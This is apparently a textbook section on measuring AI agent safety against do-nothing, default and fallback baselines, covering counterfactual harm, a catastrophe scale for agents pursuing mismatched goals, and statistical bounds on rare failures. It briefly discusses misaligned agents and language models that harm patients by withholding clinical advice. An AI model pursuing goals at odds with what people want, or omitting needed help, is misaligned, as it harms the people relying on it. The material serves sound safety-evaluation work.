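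## Judging safety against the do-nothing policy

An agent can outperform the do-nothing policy on average and still cause accidents. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a moving car crashes if nobody steers it. A safety evaluation therefore needs more than one baseline, and it should count the harms an agent causes separately from the harms it fails to prevent.

### A safety evaluation step by step

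The evaluator can proceed in five steps:

1. List the harms that matter, and decide how to measure each one, before running any tests.
2. Define the do-nothing policy, the default policy and a *safe fallback*, a simple policy that takes the system to a low-risk state when nobody can rely on the main controller.
3. Run these three policies and the agent on the same scenarios, including severe ones.
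4. For each harm that occurs under the agent, check whether it also occurs under each of the other policies.
5. Report the harms next to the task scores.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a fallback for self-driving cars in which the car gives its driver 10 seconds to take control, then flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. This is too slow in the paper's main example, where the car will hit a stationary vehicle within eight seconds. An evaluator should therefore test the fallback from the situations an agent gets into, as well as from the beginning of an episode.

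Suppose evaluators run the tank from earlier sections through 100 storms. The street floods if the tank overflows, and a neighbour's cellar floods if the valve releases water too fast. The fallback opens the valve to the largest flow the drain can carry and leaves it there, which keeps the water level in the tank low.

| Policy | Average score | Street floods | Cellar floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing (valve stays half open) | 85 | 12 | 0 |
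| Default (float switch) | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| Safe fallback | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent | 95 | 4 | 2 |

The agent has the best score and half as many floods as the do-nothing policy. Suppose a storm-by-storm comparison shows that both of the agent's cellar floods and one of its street floods happened in storms that caused no flooding under the do-nothing policy. The agent caused these three floods by acting. Its other three street floods also happened under the do-nothing policy. The float switch or the fallback prevented two of them, so the agent failed to prevent two avoidable floods. No policy prevented the third.

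The agent also prevented nine of the street floods that occurred under the do-nothing policy, but these don't simply cancel out the three new ones, because the new floods may affect different people. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes adding a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group, such as the neighbours with cellars, exceeds the average for everyone by a set amount.

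Each baseline answers a different question about safety:

| Safety question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Do the agent's actions cause new harm? | Do-nothing policy |
| Would the system become more dangerous if the agent replaced the present controller? | Default policy |
| Could the agent have prevented a harm that also occurs under inaction? | Default policy, safe fallback and any other available controller |
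| What happens if operators disconnect the agent midway? | Safe fallback, started from that moment |
| Would people be better off if nobody had deployed the agent? | No-agent condition |
| Is the risk acceptable at all? | A fixed limit, such as a legal or engineering standard |

The fixed limit matters because every policy in a comparison may be dangerous. An agent can flood the street less often than three bad controllers and still be unsafe.

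### What a clean safety record can hide

If the evaluators had counted only floods that the valve caused, the do-nothing policy would have had a perfect record even though the street flooded 12 times. Leaving the valve alone in those storms would be negligent. In other tasks, doing nothing is merely useless, as when a delivery robot avoids collisions by never leaving its charging station.

A safety limit can also be so easy to meet that it does not distinguish between policies. No policy violated the comfort limits in Li and Zhang's July test, so the violation count could not show which policies would keep people warm in January.

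*IatroBench* (2026) measures both kinds of harm in language models that give clinical advice, scoring harmful advice separately from harmful omissions. The table shows the average scores of four of its six models. Higher scores mean more harm.

| Model | Harm from acting | Harm from omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |

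A buyer who looked only at harmful advice would choose GPT-5.2 from this table, but GPT-5.2 did worse on omissions than both Opus and Mistral Large. The evidence has some weaknesses. Opus did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, and the result for GPT-5.2's omissions was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.08).

An omission score is easier to interpret next to the score for saying nothing. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark built from real electronic consultations between doctors and specialists, includes a "do nothing" comparator for this purpose. The comparator estimates the harm patients would suffer without any recommendation.

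An evaluator can combine safety and task results by setting a limit on harm and then comparing the task scores of the policies that meet it. Suppose the limit for the tank is four floods of either kind per 100 storms. The agent has six floods and fails, despite its score of 95. The float switch has four and the fallback has two, so both pass, and the float switch is the better choice because it scores 90 and the fallback scores 60. Combining task scores and floods into a single number would hide the agent's failure to meet the limit if the weight on floods were too small.

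### Harm compared with what?

The tank example classified a flood as harm from acting if it did not happen under the do-nothing policy. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. They compare each outcome with what would have happened under a chosen default action, and average only the losses. With A for the agent's return in a scenario and N for the return under the default:

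Harm = average of max(N − A, 0)

Benefit = average of max(A − N, 0)

Benefit − harm = average of (A − N)

If the default is doing nothing, the intervention value is the agent's benefit minus its harm, so two agents with the same intervention value can differ greatly in how much harm they do. In the original 20 tank scenarios, the agent's harm is (16 × 5)/20 = 4 and its benefit is (4 × 10)/20 = 2, which again gives an intervention value of 2 − 4 = −2.

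#### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to an 80% recovery rate, but compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms no one, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

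*Quantifying Harm* gives different figures for the same treatments. Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, the level of wellbeing a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another available action could have led to a better one. They set the level at being cured, since effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them.

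Their main objection to using no treatment as the default is that a doctor who treats nobody then counts as harming nobody, even though half the patients die. An evaluator whose only aim was to minimise harm would prefer this doctor to one who gives Treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that choosing a default does not mean approving of it. Their decision rule also subtracts λ times the harm from the expected outcome, instead of minimising harm alone. Treatment 2 is then worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. Because λ is the extra weight on harm, this means counting each unit of harm more than four times as heavily as a unit of benefit.

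A moderate weight on harm can still change decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, with a zero dose as the default. Reducing the dose below the most effective level could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. An evaluator who reported only the average effect would miss this option.

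#### A car that hits a fence

The dispute is easiest to see in the self-driving car example. The car steers into a safety fence to avoid the stationary vehicle, which injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues give no injury a value of 1, the fence injury 0.5 and the worse injury 0. Applying both definitions gives:

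| Definition | Default | Harm to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | The car does not intervene | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm | The car alerts Bob, who avoids the crash | 0.5 |
| Default utility | No injury (1) | 0.5 |
| Default utility | The fence injury (0.5) | 0 |

Each definition can support either side. Beckers and colleagues also define *strict harm*, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. If the car's only alternative was to carry on, the manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If alerting him was a real option and would have worked, the harm was strict. The two sides disagree about which actions were available and what Bob was entitled to expect, and neither question can be settled with a formula.

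The choice of baseline also determines whether inaction counts as harm. Richens and colleagues compare a bystander who does not treat a patient with a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment. Only the doctor causes harm, because the doctor's default is to give the treatment, while the bystander's is to do nothing. An agent in sole charge of a power grid resembles the doctor, so an evaluator should judge its inaction against a competent controller. An advisory program that runs beside an alert human operator is closer to the bystander.

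#### Which definition an evaluator can use

Each definition has awkward cases. If the default action is to follow medical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction counts as having caused no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is no treatment.

They offer their own counterexample, in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer's inaction made no difference. But the definition Beckers and colleagues use allows one to imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

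Holding facts fixed is useful in other cases. Suppose the agent floods the cellar at minute 20, and a pipe would have burst and flooded it at minute 60 if the agent had done nothing. The cellar ends up flooded either way, so comparing the final states shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the pipe did not flood the cellar. Richens and colleagues can use a version of their measure that counts only the direct effect of the agent's action. In a simulator, the evaluator can record the time and immediate cause of each harm, so that the results still include the flood the agent caused.

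For most control tasks, a default action is easier to use than a default utility because the evaluator only has to run one more policy. A default utility requires a search through everything the agent could have done. The tank agent chooses among three actions every minute for 100 minutes, so it has 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. However, a default utility sets a standard that inaction can fail to meet. An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both by measuring harm against the do-nothing policy and also counting every outcome below a fixed standard, whatever caused it.

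### Degrees of catastrophe

Knocking over a vase and destroying a city are both harmful, so an evaluator also needs a measure of severity. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale based on how much value is lost. The paper concerns AI agents that cause great damage while pursuing a goal that does not match what people want. Distance from the best achievable value cannot separate such agents from merely imperfect ones, and the worst achievable value describes an agent that sets out to do harm rather than one pursuing a mismatched goal.

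They use two other reference values:

- *Baseline value*, written V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below it is harmful.
- *Orthogonal value*, written V⊥, is the expected return when the state of the world has nothing to do with what people want.

Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

For performance between the two reference values, the highest degree that fits is:

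η = (V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥)

#### The gridworld example

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 board. The reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. People have already moved the state fairly close to the high-reward square. If nobody deploys the agent, people keep moving the state one square closer on 80% of steps.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. A path unrelated to the positions of the two squares is equally likely to be near the good square or the bad one, so the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a performance of 5 therefore has a degree of (7.8 − 5) / 7.8 ≈ 0.36, which means people got a little over a third less value than they would have had without the agent.

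#### Why a null action is different

The agent on this board can also stay put. If it does so at every step, the state never improves, because in this model people change the state only when there is no agent. The do-nothing policy therefore has a value of only 4.1, which comes from the starting position.

| Comparison for an agent that scores 5 | Reference value | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing policy | 4.1 | +0.9 |
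| No agent deployed | 7.8 | −2.8 |

Deploying the agent does harm even though its interventions help. Even the do-nothing policy has a degree of harm of (7.8 − 4.1) / 7.8 ≈ 0.47, because putting an idle agent in charge stops people from improving the state.

This gap appears outside gridworlds whenever an agent changes what people do. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. For example, a grid operator may watch the screens less closely once software is in charge. If the software then does nothing, the result is worse than if it had never been there. Marklund and colleagues mention Vanessa Kosoy's related baseline, in which the agent hands every decision to a human. This is closer to having no agent, provided the human is as attentive as before.

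#### Testing the assumptions

The scale has meaning only if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. They call exceptions contrived, but a system in an emergency could be one. If a power grid is about to collapse and nobody can stop it without the agent, the baseline value already includes the blackout. An agent that could have prevented the blackout but did nothing would then do no worse than the baseline, because the scale measures how much worse off deployment leaves people and does not measure negligence.

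Performance is also an expected value, so an agent can score well despite rare disasters. Suppose the baseline value is 80 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 90 in nine deployments out of ten and 0 in the tenth averages 81. This agent counts as beneficial on the scale, although it destroys everything of value in a tenth of its deployments.

Formally, the orthogonal value is the expected return of the path that has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe, and does not depend on what people want. This value is hard to calculate outside simple examples. No general method can find the shortest program for every task, and the choice of programming language affects which distribution is simplest. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that such paths would be disastrous in the building game Minecraft. In a Minecraft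 world of a billion cells, with 440 possible contents for each, 12 symbols of Python code are enough to describe a completely random arrangement. They think it very unlikely that such a short program could describe a city worth living in.

An evaluator would have to approximate the orthogonal value, and the choice of approximation can affect the result. In the tank, if a random water level falls inside the safe band 30% of the time, the orthogonal value is 30. If the evaluator instead uses an empty tank as the simplest case, the value is 0. With the float switch, which scores 98, as the no-agent condition, an agent that scores 95 has a degree of 0.04 under the first approximation and 0.03 under the second, so the choice hardly matters. A very bad agent that scores 50 has a degree of 0.71 or 0.49, so the choice matters most in the cases the scale is meant for.

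### Rare failures

Suppose that the agent and the default policy each complete 100 test episodes without an accident. The two records are identical, but they do not show that the policies are equally safe. If an agent has a probability p of failing in each independent episode, its chance of completing 100 without failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

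(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0295

The true failure rate could therefore be up to about 3%. At that rate, an agent that runs one such episode a week could have one or two accidents a year. For larger tests, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

Large differences in safety can easily go unnoticed in a test of 100 episodes. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without failure, while one that fails in 0.01% has a 99% chance. The first agent fails 100 times as often, but in more than a third of tests both would have a perfect record.

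Very rare accidents are practically impossible to measure this way. *Quantifying Harm* gives an example in which a car that drives at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and one that drives at 80% of the limit has one in two million. Showing that a car's rate is below one in a million would take about three million trips without a fatal accident. Even the slower car would have a 22% chance of driving that many without one.

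The bound also holds only if the episodes are independent. If the 100 episodes are small variations on 10 storms, and the agent fails in either every variation of a storm or none, the evaluator has only 10 independent results. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 3%.

Testing more of the dangerous scenarios makes better use of a limited number of episodes. If storms occur on 20% of days, 100 independent storms without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate in storms. That corresponds to 0.6% of all days if the agent never fails in calm weather. Evaluators can also record near misses, such as how close the water came to the rim. Near misses are more common than accidents, but they help only if the same faults cause both.

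### Showing that an agent is no more dangerous

A developer who wants to replace a working controller with an agent that saves money may only need to show that the agent is about as safe. A result of "no significant difference" does not establish this, because a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose that in 100 storms the agent causes one flood that the float switch avoids, and avoids one that the switch causes. The observed difference is zero, but a rough 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so the agent could plausibly cause floods in almost three more storms per 100 than the switch.

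Medical researchers handle this problem by setting a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in harm they will accept. A new treatment passes only if the whole interval for the increase lies below the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the 100-storm test does not show that the agent is safe enough. Suppose the evaluator then runs 2,000 storms, of which 12 cause a flood only under the agent and 10 only under the float switch. The agent's flood rate is 0.1 points higher, with an interval from about −0.4 to +0.6, so it passes.

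The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results and base it on how bad the harm is. One extra flooded street per 100 storms might be acceptable where one extra death would not be. Each serious harm needs its own margin, because if all harms were averaged, an agent that caused more deaths could still pass by preventing enough flooded cellars.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the margin. In the 100-storm comparison, the street flooded in 12 storms under the do-nothing policy and in four under the float switch. An agent with 12 floods would be no worse than inaction, but it would flood the street three times as often as the float switch it replaced. A developer who wants to replace the float switch should therefore test the agent for non-inferiority against it. If a later agent replaces this one, the evaluator should still use the float switch as the reference, because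 five successive replacements, each one percentage point worse than the last, would add five floods per 100 storms.
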